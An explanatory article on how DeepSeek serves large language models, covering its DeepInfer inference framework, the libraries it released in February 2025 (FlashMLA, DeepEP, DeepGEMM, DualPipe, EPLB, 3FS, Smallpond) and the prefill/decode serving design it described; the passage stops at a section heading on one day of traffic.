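# DeepInfer and DeepSeek's earlier releases of its AI infrastructure software

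## How a large language model is served to users

DeepInfer is the software with which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek runs a large language model for its users. DeepSeek published the code on 20 October 2026. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, reported that the company's own commercial service runs on it. DeepSeek puts the load on a single cluster of its machines at 155 trillion tokens a day, or about 1.8 billion a second. (A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a word or part of one.)

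In its announcement, carried in Global Times' *DeepSeek announces open-sourcing inference framework DeepInfer to reduce compute costs, energy consumption* (2026), DeepSeek said that the framework's efficiency directly determines the computing costs and power consumption of an AI service. Other companies already sell access to DeepSeek's models, since anyone may download them, and those companies can now use DeepSeek's serving code as well. In April 2025, DeepSeek had decided against publishing its engine. It is hard to judge why DeepSeek changed course without knowing how much it gave away, which depends on what it takes to run a model of this size for a very large number of people.

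Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang had co-founded in 2015 and that paid for DeepSeek's early work. DeepSeek became widely known in January 2025, when it launched a free chatbot alongside its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and the chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. DeepSeek's models have open weights, which means that anyone can download the trained parameters, but the company does not publish the training data. It also charges by the token for access through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to the models. Its V4 models came out in April 2026 and V4.1-Flash in September. At its release, DeepInfer could run only V4.1-Flash.

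### One request, two stages

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and the program that schedules the requests and runs the model across many chips is called an inference engine. When a user pastes in a 1,000-token contract and asks what the notice period is, the model processes the text through a stack of layers. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 61. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each token separately. The feed-forward part usually has more parameters than the attention part.

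For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of all the tokens before it, and the closer the match, the more that earlier token's value contributes to the result. In a standard language model, a token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it, so they stay the same as the text grows. The engine can therefore store them in the KV cache, short for keys and values, instead of computing them again.

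In the first stage, prefill, the model runs all 1,000 tokens of the contract through its layers together, which fills the KV cache and produces the first token of the answer. In the second stage, decode, the model runs that token through every layer, reads the KV cache and produces the next token, then repeats the process with each new token until the answer is complete. A 300-token answer needs 299 decode passes, and each must wait for the previous one to finish. In *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, Ma and Patterson (2026) call prefill inherently parallel and decode inherently sequential.

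Users notice both stages. According to *PackInfer* (2026), a paper on faster attention, prefill determines the time to first token, which is the pause before any text appears. Decode then determines how fast the rest of the text arrives.

### Why decode wastes a chip

Before a chip can calculate with a parameter, it has to fetch the parameter from memory, and modern chips calculate far faster than they fetch. In *Think Before You Grid-Search*, Liu (2026) calculates that Nvidia's H100 can do about 590 low-precision operations for every byte it reads, based on 1,979 trillion operations and 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The ratio is the same for the H800, the version for China on which DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. The gap has been growing for years. According to Ma and Patterson, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips, measured at high precision, increased 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while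 their memory bandwidth increased only 17-fold.

In a simple model that stores each parameter in one byte and uses every parameter for every token, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. During prefill of the 1,000-token contract, the chip reads a parameter once and applies it to all 1,000 tokens, which makes 2,000 operations per byte. That is well above 590, so arithmetic limits the speed. During decode, the chip reads the same parameter for only one token, which makes two operations per byte, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, waiting for memory.

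Batching is the main remedy. The parameters are the same for all users, so an engine can gather the current tokens of many users' requests, read each parameter once and apply it to all of them. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) describes this as a sort of economy of scale, in which many users share a fixed overhead. In the simple model above, a batch of 295 requests would bring the chip to its 590 operations per byte. Throughput, the number of tokens the whole system produces in a second, rises almost in proportion to batch size up to about that point. Larger batches also make each pass somewhat longer, so each user may see text arrive more slowly, and the operator has to decide how much slowing customers will tolerate. A busy service has an advantage that software cannot provide, because it always has enough requests waiting to fill a large batch.

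The KV cache spoils this neat picture. Every request has a cache of its own, and at each step the chip must read all of it. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MegaScale-Infer*, explain that batching therefore does nothing for the attention part of decode: twice the requests means twice the cache to read. The caches also take up room. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size for one request as

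2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 stands for keys and values, the last for two bytes per number, and a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs side by side. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.3 GB at a length of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at 128,000. An H100 has 80 GB in all. *PipeMax* (2026), a paper on cheaper serving hardware, puts the cache for 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each at about 133 GB, and that is for a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B. Often an operator runs out of memory long before the batch is as large as the arithmetic would allow.

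DeepSeek addressed this problem in the design of its models before turning to the serving software. Its multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list and stores only that list. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, reports 70 KB of cache per token for DeepSeek-V3, against 516 KB for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 GB for DeepSeek-V3 and 66 GB for Llama 3.1.

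*FlashAccel* (2026), another hardware paper, describes how engines usually keep a finished request's cache in memory in case a later request can use it, and delete old caches when space runs short. This is worthwhile in chat because each new message is sent with the whole conversation before it. If the conversation's cache is still in memory, prefill only has to process the new message. The cache hit rate is the share of input tokens that an operator can skip processing in this way, and a high rate saves a great deal of computation.

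### Mixture of experts and the need for many chips

Unlike in the model described so far, each token in DeepSeek's large models uses only some of the parameters. In this design, called a mixture of experts, most layers have many small feed-forward networks (the experts) instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each of these layers in DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Each token uses 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. V4.1-Flash uses a smaller share of its parameters per token. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from the project behind a popular open-source engine, lists 552 billion parameters in the main part of the model, of which 8 billion are active for each prompt token and 16 billion for each answer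 token.

This saves a lot of arithmetic but no memory, since the next token may need any of the experts and, as Patel and Singh note, all of them have to stay loaded. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs nine 80 GB chips before storing any user's cache.

It also thins out the batches, which is the less obvious trouble. Say an engine decodes 1,000 tokens at once, one for each of 1,000 requests. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, so an expert receives on average

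1,000 × 8 / 256 ≈ 31 tokens.

A batch that would have kept a conventional model's feed-forward layers fully busy gives each expert about 62 operations per byte, roughly a tenth of what the chip can do. To average 295 tokens per expert, the engine would need to process some 9,400 requests at once. The problem is worst with small batches. Liu calculates that 64 tokens use about 87% of the 256 experts in a layer if the router spreads them evenly, so the chips read nearly the whole model even though each expert processes an average of only two tokens. Zhu and colleagues find the same effect in Mixtral 8x22B, which has far fewer experts and uses two of its eight for each token. An older Nvidia chip, the A100, needs a batch of 156 tokens to keep its arithmetic units busy, but in Mixtral a batch of that size gives each expert only 39 tokens and uses 25% of the chip's capacity.

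Almost no single chip could hold the caches for 9,400 requests. Expert parallelism solves this by spreading the experts over many chips. With 64 chips (EP64), each holds four of the 256 experts in a layer. Suppose each chip also handles 150 users' requests and stores their caches. A chip serving all the experts alone would have fewer than five tokens per expert. By pooling their tokens, 9,600 in all, the 64 chips give each expert about 300. Each chip reads only its own four experts per layer, and it has memory left for caches because it no longer stores the other 252.

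When a layer's experts are spread across chips, the chips must send each token to wherever its experts are and then send the results back. In both exchanges, every chip may send data to every other. Zhao and colleagues estimate how much this alone limits speed. They assume one expert per chip and about 32 tokens per expert, a compromise between efficient use of the chip and delay on the network. Over a network of 400 gigabits a second, the two exchanges take 121 microseconds. The engine alternates between two half-batches, calculating one while the other is in transit, so the total is 242 microseconds per layer and 14.76 milliseconds for 61 layers. This would limit each user to about 67 tokens a second. With the much faster links inside one of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens a second, a figure that Zhao and colleagues call purely theoretical. Neither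 estimate accounts for routers spreading tokens unevenly, which makes all the other chips wait for the one that holds a popular expert.

Few users of open weights therefore have enough hardware to serve such a model efficiently. Riley reports that the smallest deployment DeepSeek describes as efficient for DeepInfer has 64 chips for prefill and another 64 for decode. Separating the two stages, known as prefill-decode disaggregation, is useful because prefill mainly loads the arithmetic units while decode mainly loads the memory. It also prevents a long prompt from delaying answers that are already being generated.

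### Four things a company can publish

"Open source" can cover very different amounts of all this. It helps to separate four levels.

| What the company publishes | What it contains | What an outsider still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained parameters | Software that runs them efficiently |
| Separate libraries | Kernels, which are small programs for one operation on a chip, and code that moves data between chips | An engine that puts the pieces to work together |
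| An inference engine | The program that forms batches, manages each chip's memory and runs the model over many chips | The systems that turn many running engines into one service |
| A complete service | Also the storage of caches across machines, the distribution of requests over copies of the model, monitoring and recovery from failures | Chips, electricity and customers |

Turning a model's weights into a service takes considerable work. DeepSeek-V3's weights had been public since December 2024. In May 2025 the team behind SGLang, another open-source engine, wrote in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) that DeepSeek's models "require an advanced system for efficient serving at scale", and explained how they had matched the performance of DeepSeek's own system. They used 12 machines with eight H100s each, and each machine processed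 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second. It took these specialists some months to build what the weights didn't provide, and several of DeepSeek's libraries were already public by then. This suggests that keeping the engine secret protected DeepSeek's lead for months rather than years.

A complete service needs more than an engine. Red Hat's *Designing distributed AI inference* (2026), a guide for companies that run their own models, calls the choice of engine only the foundation, because it does not settle how a service grows with demand or balances cost against performance. DeepInfer belongs on this third level, the complete service. According to Riley, DeepSeek withheld its code for managing the KV cache and balancing load because, it said, both are tightly coupled to its internal infrastructure. On the same day, however, DeepSeek did publish one piece of the complete service,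 deepseek-recipe, which translates between API requests and the token sequences a model works with.

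## The libraries released in February 2025

Twenty months before DeepInfer, DeepSeek published a set of separate libraries without the engine that tied them together. In February 2025, a month after its chatbot became famous, DeepSeek (2025) announced that it would open five code repositories, one a day from 24 February, in an event it called Open Source Week. It described the repositories as "humble building blocks of our online service". It published more than five, because it released several on each of the fourth and fifth days. On a sixth day it described its whole serving system but did not release the code.

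| Release | Date | What it speeds up | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashMLA | 24 February | Attention over a compressed KV cache | Inference |
| DeepEP | 25 February | Exchange of tokens between chips that hold different experts | Both |
| DeepGEMM | 26 February | 8-bit matrix multiplication | Both |
| DualPipe | 27 February | Training on a chain of chips | Training |
| EPLB | 27 February | Even distribution of work among experts | Mainly inference |
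| 3FS | 28 February | Reading and writing data | Both |
| Smallpond | 28 February | Preparation of large data sets | Mainly training |

DeepSeek wrote most of this code for Nvidia's H800. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, but its links to other chips in the same machine are less than half as fast. Nvidia slowed the links to comply with American export rules. That probably explains why so much of the week's code deals with moving data. DeepSeek ran most of the benchmarks itself.

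### FlashMLA

FlashMLA is a kernel for attention during decoding. DeepSeek needed its own because of how its models compress the KV cache. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads of a layer share one list of 576 numbers per token. Each head compares its query with the whole list, which acts as the key, and the first 512 numbers also act as the value. At two bytes per number, the list takes 1,152 bytes per layer, and 61 layers add up to the 70 KB per token that Zhao and colleagues reported.

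The kernel can read each list from memory once and use it for all 128 heads. Each head does a multiplication and an addition for every number it uses, so for each byte of cache the chip does

128 × 2 × (576 + 512) / 1,152 ≈ 242 operations.

At 16-bit precision, the H800 can do about 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory, half its 8-bit figure. Reading a parameter for a single request allows only two. DeepSeek's attention therefore comes close to keeping both the memory and the arithmetic units busy, which is rare in decode, and a kernel that uses either one badly will lose speed.

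According to DeepSeek, FlashMLA reads up to 3,000 GB a second out of a possible 3,350 when memory bandwidth is the limit. When arithmetic is the limit, the company said, the first version did 580 trillion operations a second out of a possible 990 trillion or so. Arithmetic becomes the limit with speculative decoding, in which a draft model that needs less compute proposes several tokens and the main model checks them together. Checking two tokens of the same request together doubles the number of operations per byte read, because both tokens use the same cache.

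The kernel also handles requests of very different lengths. It accepts a cache split into 64-token blocks stored anywhere in memory. The 1,000-token contract would need 16 blocks and leave only 24 token slots empty, and the engine can add blocks as the answer grows instead of reserving space for the longest possible answer.

DeepSeek has since extended FlashMLA. According to the *FlashMLA* documentation, a new version in April 2025 was 5% to 15% faster on workloads limited by arithmetic and reached 660 trillion operations a second. A bigger change came in September 2025 with DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with sparse attention, in which each token attends only to a selection of earlier tokens. The engine gives the kernel a list of their positions, and the kernel reads only those entries, so its work stops growing with the length of the text once the selection reaches its maximum size.

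The sparse decode kernel also stores the cache more compactly. The 512 numbers that serve as both key and value take one byte each, plus 16 bytes of scale factors to restore their magnitude. The other 64 numbers, which encode a token's position, keep two bytes each for accuracy. Each token therefore takes 656 bytes per layer instead of 1,152, or 40 KB instead of 70 KB across 61 layers. The kernel converts the numbers back to 16 bits before it calculates, and it performs 410 trillion operations a second, compared with 660 trillion for ordinary decode. This is still worthwhile for long texts because the kernel has far fewer tokens to process.

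FlashMLA now also runs on Nvidia's newer B200. Sparse prefill reaches 1,450 trillion operations a second on that chip, but sparse decode reaches only 350 trillion, less than on the older H800. DeepSeek says sparse decode on the B200 "is not really optimized yet". In August 2025, Nvidia contributed kernels for standard attention on the B200, including the backward calculation that training requires, so the library is no longer only for inference. AMD and several Chinese chipmakers, including MetaX and Moore Threads, have versions for their own chips.

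### DeepEP

DeepEP handles the exchange of data between chips that expert parallelism requires. Finn explains the task in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* using an example with eight chips split across two machines. Each chip holds two of the 16 experts, and each token uses two experts. A token whose attention ran on the first chip may need one expert on the third chip and another on the sixth, which is in the other machine. The "dispatch" kernel sends a copy of the token to each of those chips. The "combine" kernel returns the two results to the first chip and adds them, weighted by the router's scores. Finn credits DeepEP with setting the form these kernels now take.

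General communication software is bad at this because the messages are so small. In DeepSeek-V3, a token is a list of 7,168 numbers, or about 7 KB at one byte each. According to UCCL, a project that builds a rival library, Nvidia's standard library, NCCL, is designed for large transfers, and the fixed time needed to start each 7 KB message is longer than the time to send its data. With DeepEP, the chip instructs the network card directly, without going through the machine's main processor.

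One of the two sets of kernels is built for high throughput in training and prefill, where thousands of tokens are sent together. On the H800s that DeepSeek tested, data can move at up to 160 GB a second between chips in the same machine, but only 50 GB a second between machines. A token with three experts in another machine should therefore cross the slow network once, and then travel to the three chips over the fast links. DeepSeek designed the model with this in mind. The router first picks four groups of experts and then takes all eight experts from those groups, which limits the number of machines a token has to be sent to. In a table from mid-2025, DeepSeek's *DeepEP* lists dispatch speeds of 153 GB a second within one machine and 51 GB a second across 64 chips. These speeds are partly due to Tencent, whose network engineers made the kernels up to 30% faster in April 2025.

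The low-latency set is for decode, where each chip has few tokens and users are waiting. DeepSeek tested it with 128 tokens per chip.

| Chips | Dispatch | Combine | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77 µs | 114 µs | 191 µs |
| 64 | 173 µs | 314 µs | 487 µs |
| 256 | 194 µs | 360 µs | 554 µs |

Combine is slower because it sends results using two bytes per number. Each chip sends 128 × 8 × 7,168 bytes, or 7.3 MB, and gets back 14.7 MB. At the full network speed of 50 GB a second, that would take 440 microseconds, so the 487 microseconds for 64 chips is only about 11% longer. But DeepSeek-V3 repeats the exchange in 58 layers, which adds up to 28 milliseconds for every new token. No software could reduce this by much on the same network, so the engine has to do other work during the delay.

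DeepEP makes this possible by separating the start of a transfer from its end. The engine can start a dispatch for one half-batch and work on the other while the tokens travel. When it needs the tokens, it calls a function that waits for any that haven't arrived. In the meantime, the transfer uses none of the chip's streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the 132 blocks of arithmetic units on an H800. The high-throughput kernels, however, use 24 SMs in DeepSeek's example settings, or 18% of the total.

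DeepSeek described the week's code as "battle-tested in production", which was true of its own cluster, but other users had to adjust it. DeepEP's default settings suit DeepSeek's machines, and DeepSeek recommends that others run all the tests and choose new settings. For extra speed, DeepEP's first version also reads changing data with an instruction that Nvidia intended for data that does not change, and Nvidia's documentation does not define the result. DeepSeek's engineers found by testing that this worked on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H800. They guessed at the reason and supplied a switch to turn it off. Nous Research's *Field Notes on Scaling MoE Expert Parallelism with DeepEP* describes how a team added DeepEP to the training program Torchtitan and found that the kernels for chips within one machine slowed down badly as the team used more chips. The team then had to work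 out how many SMs to give those kernels.

By May 2026, DeepSeek had rewritten *DeepEP*. The second version replaces the two sets of functions with one interface and supports expert parallelism over as many as 2,048 chips. For training a model like DeepSeek-V3, it is at least as fast and needs four to six SMs instead of 24, which frees about another 14% of the chip's SMs for calculation. It also calculates the right number of SMs automatically, which should spare users some of the trouble Nous Research had. However, the new version uses more memory and drops the low-latency mode that used no SMs. Nvidia has adapted DeepEP's low-latency kernels for its own communication library.

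### DeepGEMM

Most of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. Chips multiply 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers and read 8-bit parameters in half the time, but 8-bit numbers are much less precise. DeepGEMM (GEMM stands for general matrix multiplication) addresses two problems with using 8-bit numbers.

An 8-bit number can only cover a narrow range. If a whole matrix shares one scale factor, a few very large values make that factor large, and many small values round to zero. DeepSeek-V3 uses a separate scale factor for each small group of numbers, so an extreme value affects only its own group. Most existing kernels did not support this.

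The other problem is that the Hopper chip's fast multiplication units lose precision when they add up a long series of products. On a calculator that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 ten times still gives 100, but adding the ten 0.4s together first gives 4, and adding that to 100 gives 104. DeepGEMM similarly uses the fast units to add up a short series, then moves the partial sum to the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, which keep a more precise total.

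The library compiles its kernels when the program first needs them. By then the size of the matrices is known, so the compiler can treat it as fixed and produce simpler, faster code. DeepGEMM can also divide the work to fit the chip. DeepSeek's *DeepGEMM* gives the example of a result with 256 rows and 7,168 columns. In blocks of 128 by 128 it makes

(256 / 128) × (7,168 / 128) = 112 blocks,

one for each of 112 SMs, and the other 20 do nothing. Blocks 112 columns wide give 128 pieces and leave only four SMs idle. Programmers usually avoid a width like 112 because it isn't a power of two.

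For mixture-of-experts models, DeepGEMM multiplies the matrices of several experts at once. In training and prefill, it places the experts' tokens one after another in a single long matrix. In decode, the engine saves time by recording the whole sequence of operations in advance and replaying it, but the number of tokens per expert changes at every step. DeepGEMM therefore gives each expert a section of fixed size and calculates only the part that holds real tokens. DeepEP's low-latency kernels can deliver tokens in this form.

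DeepSeek advertised a speed of more than 1,350 trillion operations a second for DeepGEMM, about 69% of the H800's theoretical peak. Its advantage over DeepSeek's previous kernels depended heavily on batch size. With 64 tokens it was 1.4 to 2.7 times as fast, but with 4,096 tokens it was only 1.0 to 1.2 times as fast. DeepGEMM therefore helped most in decode, where batches are typically small. Where the gain was largest, it still read memory at only half the possible speed, so the older kernel must have been slow there. With other matrix shapes, DeepGEMM reached about 80% of the possible speed. DeepSeek says it had carefully tuned the older kernels using Nvidia's CUTLASS library, but outsiders can't verify how good they were. DeepSeek also wrote that DeepGEMM "does not behave very well on some shapes" and invited improvements.

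The core of the library was about 300 lines long, and DeepSeek recommended it as a way to learn how such kernels work. Its strangest optimization began when DeepSeek's engineers noticed that the same kernel ran faster when compiled with a newer version of Nvidia's compiler. They compared the machine code and found that one bit differed in a series of addition instructions. They then wrote a script to change bits in other instructions of the compiled program, which made it more than 10% faster in some cases. They called their explanation for the speedup "just a guess".

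During 2025 DeepSeek added the backward calculations for training, a kernel that helps select the tokens for sparse attention, and support for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200. It was still changing the code in late February 2026.

### DualPipe

DualPipe is a schedule for training a model on a chain of chips, and has no role in serving models. The first chip holds the first few layers, the second chip the next few, and so on. Training data goes forward through the layers, and then the chips work backward through them to calculate how to change each parameter. To keep the whole chain busy, the program splits each batch into micro-batches and sends them through one after another. The last chips still have nothing to do until the first micro-batch reaches them, and other chips are idle at the end.

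Mixture-of-experts models make this worse because experts exchange data in every layer. UW SyFI's *Introducing Piper* (2026), about a system for programming such schedules, cites DeepSeek's finding that this communication took about as long as the calculation when training DeepSeek-V3. If the chips did one after the other, they would spend about half their time waiting.

DualPipe pairs the forward pass of one micro-batch with the backward pass of another on the same chip, so the chip can compute one while the other's tokens are in transit. The schedule feeds micro-batches in from both ends of the chain of chips so that both kinds of work are available most of the time. The first chip then needs the first layers for one direction and the last layers for the other, so the cluster has to hold two complete copies of the model.

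In Sea AI Lab's *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, researchers compare the idle time of several schedules. For d chips, a common older schedule leaves each chip idle for

(d − 1)(F + B),

where F is the time for a forward pass through one chip's layers and B the time for a backward pass. DualPipe's idle time is

(d/2 − 1)(F&B + B − 3W),

where F&B is the time for an overlapping pair and W is the part of the backward pass that works out the parameter changes. No other chip is waiting for those results, so the schedule can postpone that part and use it to fill gaps. With eight chips and F = 1, B = 2 and W = 1, the older schedule has 21 units of idle time. DualPipe has six even if the overlap saves nothing at all (F&B = 3), and fewer if it does.

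Sea AI Lab objected to DualPipe's second copy of the model. The first and last chips hold the same layers, as do the second and second-to-last, and so on along the chain. The same schedule can run on half the chain, whose chips together hold the model only once. This doubles the data passed along the chain, but Sea AI Lab considers that minor compared with the traffic between experts. DeepSeek was evidently convinced, because it later added this version to the repository as DualPipeV and credited Sea AI Lab.

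DeepSeek gave no speed figure for DualPipe when it released the code, but on the same day it published recordings of its training and inference runs to show how calculation and communication overlapped.

### EPLB

EPLB, the expert parallelism load balancer, stores extra copies of popular experts to reduce the time spent waiting for the chips that hold them. Zhang (2025), in *Code Review*, found that it is a single Python file of about 160 lines, which took about an hour to read.

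The program starts from an estimate of how many tokens each expert will receive, usually based on recent traffic. It gives the first spare place to the expert with the most tokens, then recalculates the tokens per copy and gives the next place to the expert with the most per copy. When all the places are full, it assigns the copies to chips, starting with the busiest copy and choosing the chip with the least work that still has room.

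For example, suppose three chips share six experts, A to F, which receive 840, 360, 200, 160, 140 and 100 tokens, an average of 600 per chip. If each chip holds only two experts, the chip with A has at least 940 tokens, even when its other expert is F, the smallest. If each chip has room for a third expert, there is space for three extra copies. The first goes to A, which leaves 420 tokens for each of its two copies. That is still more than B's 360, so A also gets the second, and its three copies have 280 each. The third goes to B, whose two copies have 180 each.

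| | Two experts per chip | Tokens | Three experts per chip | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A, F | 940 | A, C, F | 580 |
| Chip 2 | B, E | 500 | A, B, D | 620 |
| Chip 3 | C, D | 360 | A, B, E | 600 |

The busiest chip has 620 tokens instead of 940. If time is proportional to tokens, the layer finishes 34% sooner on the same chips. The results are the same because all copies of an expert are identical. However, each chip stores three experts instead of two, which leaves less memory for users' caches.

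DeepSeek published no measurements for EPLB, but there are some from SGLang. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) reports tests of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 Hopper chips with questions from three standard test sets. Each answer was only one token long, so the tests measured prefill and not decode. Here is the total number of tokens a second:

| Questions | No EPLB | EPLB, no extra copies | EPLB, 16 extra copies |
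|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 28,968 | 30,392 | 30,638 |
| GPQA | 23,201 | 26,322 | 26,124 |
| GSM8K | 29,649 | 33,058 | 34,026 |

With 16 extra copies of experts, EPLB raised throughput by 6% to 15%, but most of the gain came from rearranging the experts. The copies themselves added at most 3%, and with GPQA they slightly reduced throughput. They may have helped so little because there were only 16 chips. Each chip holds 16 different experts per layer, and heavily used experts tend to balance out lightly used ones. With 64 chips and four experts on each, this balancing happens much less, so copies should be more useful.

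EPLB's other weakness is that it plans ahead using past traffic. If C receives 350 tokens in the next batch instead of 200, and B receives 210 instead of 360, EPLB still divides A's tokens equally among its three copies. Chip 1 then has 280 + 350 + 100 = 730 tokens, while the other chips have 545 and 525.

A newer program, *Linear-Programming-Based Load Balancer (LPLB)*, corrects this for each batch. It leaves the experts where they are and changes how many tokens go to each copy. SGLang's engineers built their own version, which looks for the smallest possible M such that

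- no chip has more than M tokens, and
- the tokens sent to all the copies of an expert add up to that expert's total.

In the example, the solution sends 150 of A's tokens to Chip 1, 335 to Chip 2 and 355 to Chip 3, after which every chip has exactly 600. In LMSYS's tests with extra copies, the method increased throughput by 0.8% to 7.3% over EPLB alone. Without extra copies, there is no choice of where to send tokens, and the calculation made the system 1% to 1.6% slower. The original LPLB, which its documentation calls early research, is for training. Its calculation takes about 100 microseconds even within a single machine, which is long compared with the 173 microseconds DeepEP takes for a dispatch in decode.

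### 3FS and Smallpond

The Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, stores data for both training and inference. Training programs read huge numbers of small samples in random order and periodically save a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state from which they can resume after a failure. If storage is slow, thousands of expensive chips sit idle.

3FS spreads files over the solid-state drives of many storage machines, and any other machine can read from all of them at once over a fast network. Programs therefore don't have to run near the data they use. 3FS also guarantees strong consistency, which means that once a program has finished writing something, every other program that reads it gets the new version. This makes programs simpler to write because they don't have to check for outdated data.

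DeepSeek reported that a cluster of 180 machines delivered 6.6 TiB a second, or about 40 GB a second from each. It also reported that during inference, a machine looking up stored KV caches can read more than 40 GiB a second at peak, enough to load the caches of about 600,000 tokens a second at DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB per token. A service can therefore store the caches of old conversations outside the chips' scarce memory and still load them quickly for reuse.

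3FS was the oldest software released that week. DeepSeek had described it in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, a paper for the supercomputing conference SC24 in 2024. The paper describes a cluster of 10,000 older Nvidia A100 chips, built from cheaper parts than Nvidia's own systems. According to the paper, the cluster came close to the performance of those systems at half the cost and with 40% less energy, and 3FS was part of the software that made it work. DeepSeek thus had a storage system for large-scale training well before it had a chatbot with millions of users, and later used the system for inference too.

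Smallpond prepares data sets that are too large for one machine. It divides the data into parts and processes each part with DuckDB, a compact open-source database program. It stores the files in 3FS. DeepSeek tested smallpond and 3FS together on GraySort, a standard test of sorting speed. Using 25 storage machines, the system sorted 110.5 TiB in about half an hour, or 3.66 TiB a minute. As of February 2026, DeepSeek was still updating 3FS, which is available under the permissive MIT licence.

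### The libraries in DeepInfer

When DeepSeek announced DeepInfer in October 2026, it presented the framework as the next step after these libraries. 杨 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek 宣布将内部推理框架 DeepInfer 开源* that the company said it had already open-sourced its models, its inference kernels and its tools for TileLang, a language for writing kernels, and had now decided to open-source the framework itself.

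DeepInfer balances load between experts, according to Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, a Chinese article that examines the code. DeepInfer also spreads experts over 64 to 128 chips during decode, so it depends on the kind of exchange between chips that DeepEP provides. DeepSeek withheld the part that stores caches across machines, where 3FS would be used.

Leiphone mentions FlashMLA and DeepGEMM as examples of kernels that let the chips finish each decode pass sooner. The main processor still needed time between passes to record the new tokens and prepare the next batch, so as the kernels got faster, the chips spent a larger share of their time waiting for the engine. DeepSeek did not release the engine in February 2025.

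## The serving system DeepSeek described but did not release in 2025

On 1 March 2025, the day after it released 3FS, DeepSeek ended Open Source Week by describing the system behind its chatbot. DeepSeek's *Day 6* explains how the system served V3 and R1, two models with the same architecture, and gives figures from one day of real traffic, including a theoretical profit margin of 545%. The design was more useful than the figures to engineers elsewhere, who already had the weights and many of the kernels but no plan for putting them together.

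### Larger groups for decode than for prefill

DeepSeek ran prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, with eight H800s in each machine.

| | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in a group | 4 | 18 |
| Chips in a group | 32 | 144 |
| Routed experts on each chip, per layer | 9 | 2 |
| Shared experts on each chip, per layer | 1 | 1 |

Each group has room for 288 routed experts per layer, 32 more than the model has, and the extra 32 places hold copies of busy experts. DeepSeek spread only the routed experts across the group's chips. Every chip keeps its own copy of the attention parameters and the shared expert, and handles its own share of the requests.

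Decode needs the larger group because each request usually contributes only one token per pass. In prefill, a single 4,000-token prompt gives each expert 4,000 × 8 / 256 = 125 tokens on average, so a few prompts are enough to keep the arithmetic units busy.

DeepSeek's traffic figures allow a rough estimate of how much the pooling helped. A decode machine produced 14,800 tokens a second and each user received 20 to 22 a second, so a machine was working on about 700 requests at once. If the machines had not pooled their tokens, each expert would have received about 22 per pass. An 18-machine group had about 12,700 requests in progress, which gives

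12,700 × 8 / 288 ≈ 350 tokens

for each copy of an expert, or half that once the engine splits the batch in two. Each chip had about 88 requests, with an average of 4,989 tokens in the cache. At 70 KB per token, that comes to about 31 GB of the chip's 80 GB.

### Hiding the time spent on the network

In prefill, the engine alternates between two half-batches to hide the transfers. This works less well in decode, where the stages take very different amounts of time. When the caches are long, for example, attention can take much longer than the experts' calculation. With simple alternation, each half-batch then has one transfer that runs during the other's long attention step and one that runs during the other's short expert step. If the second transfer takes longer than that expert step, the chip is idle until the transfer finishes.

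DeepSeek's solution was to cut attention into two steps. With dispatch, the experts' calculation and combine, that makes a pipeline of five stages. Here is a simplified order for half-batches A and B:

| The chip calculates | Meanwhile, on the network |
|---|---|
| A: first part of attention | B: dispatch |
| B: experts | Nothing |
| A: second part of attention | B: combine |
| B: first part of attention | A: dispatch |
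| A: experts | Nothing |
| B: second part of attention | A: combine |

Every transfer now runs beside half of an attention calculation, and the short expert steps no longer have to cover one.

### Three load balancers

This timing fails if one chip has more work than the others, because the whole group waits for it. DeepSeek used a separate load balancer for each of three causes of this imbalance.

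Suppose that during prefill one chip has a single 16,000-token prompt and another has sixteen 1,000-token prompts. Both send the same number of tokens to the experts, but their attention work differs. In ordinary attention, each token is compared with all the tokens before it, so the long prompt takes about 128 million comparisons per head and the short ones take about 8 million in total. The prefill balancer is meant to even out both the attention work and the number of tokens.

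In decode, the corresponding quantities are total cache size and the number of requests. A chip handling one 100,000-token conversation reads as much cache as a chip handling twenty 5,000-token conversations, but it sends the experts one token instead of twenty.

The third balancer, EPLB, handles heavily used experts. DeepSeek had published EPLB's code two days earlier. It published the goals of the other two balancers but no algorithm for either.

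### One day of traffic

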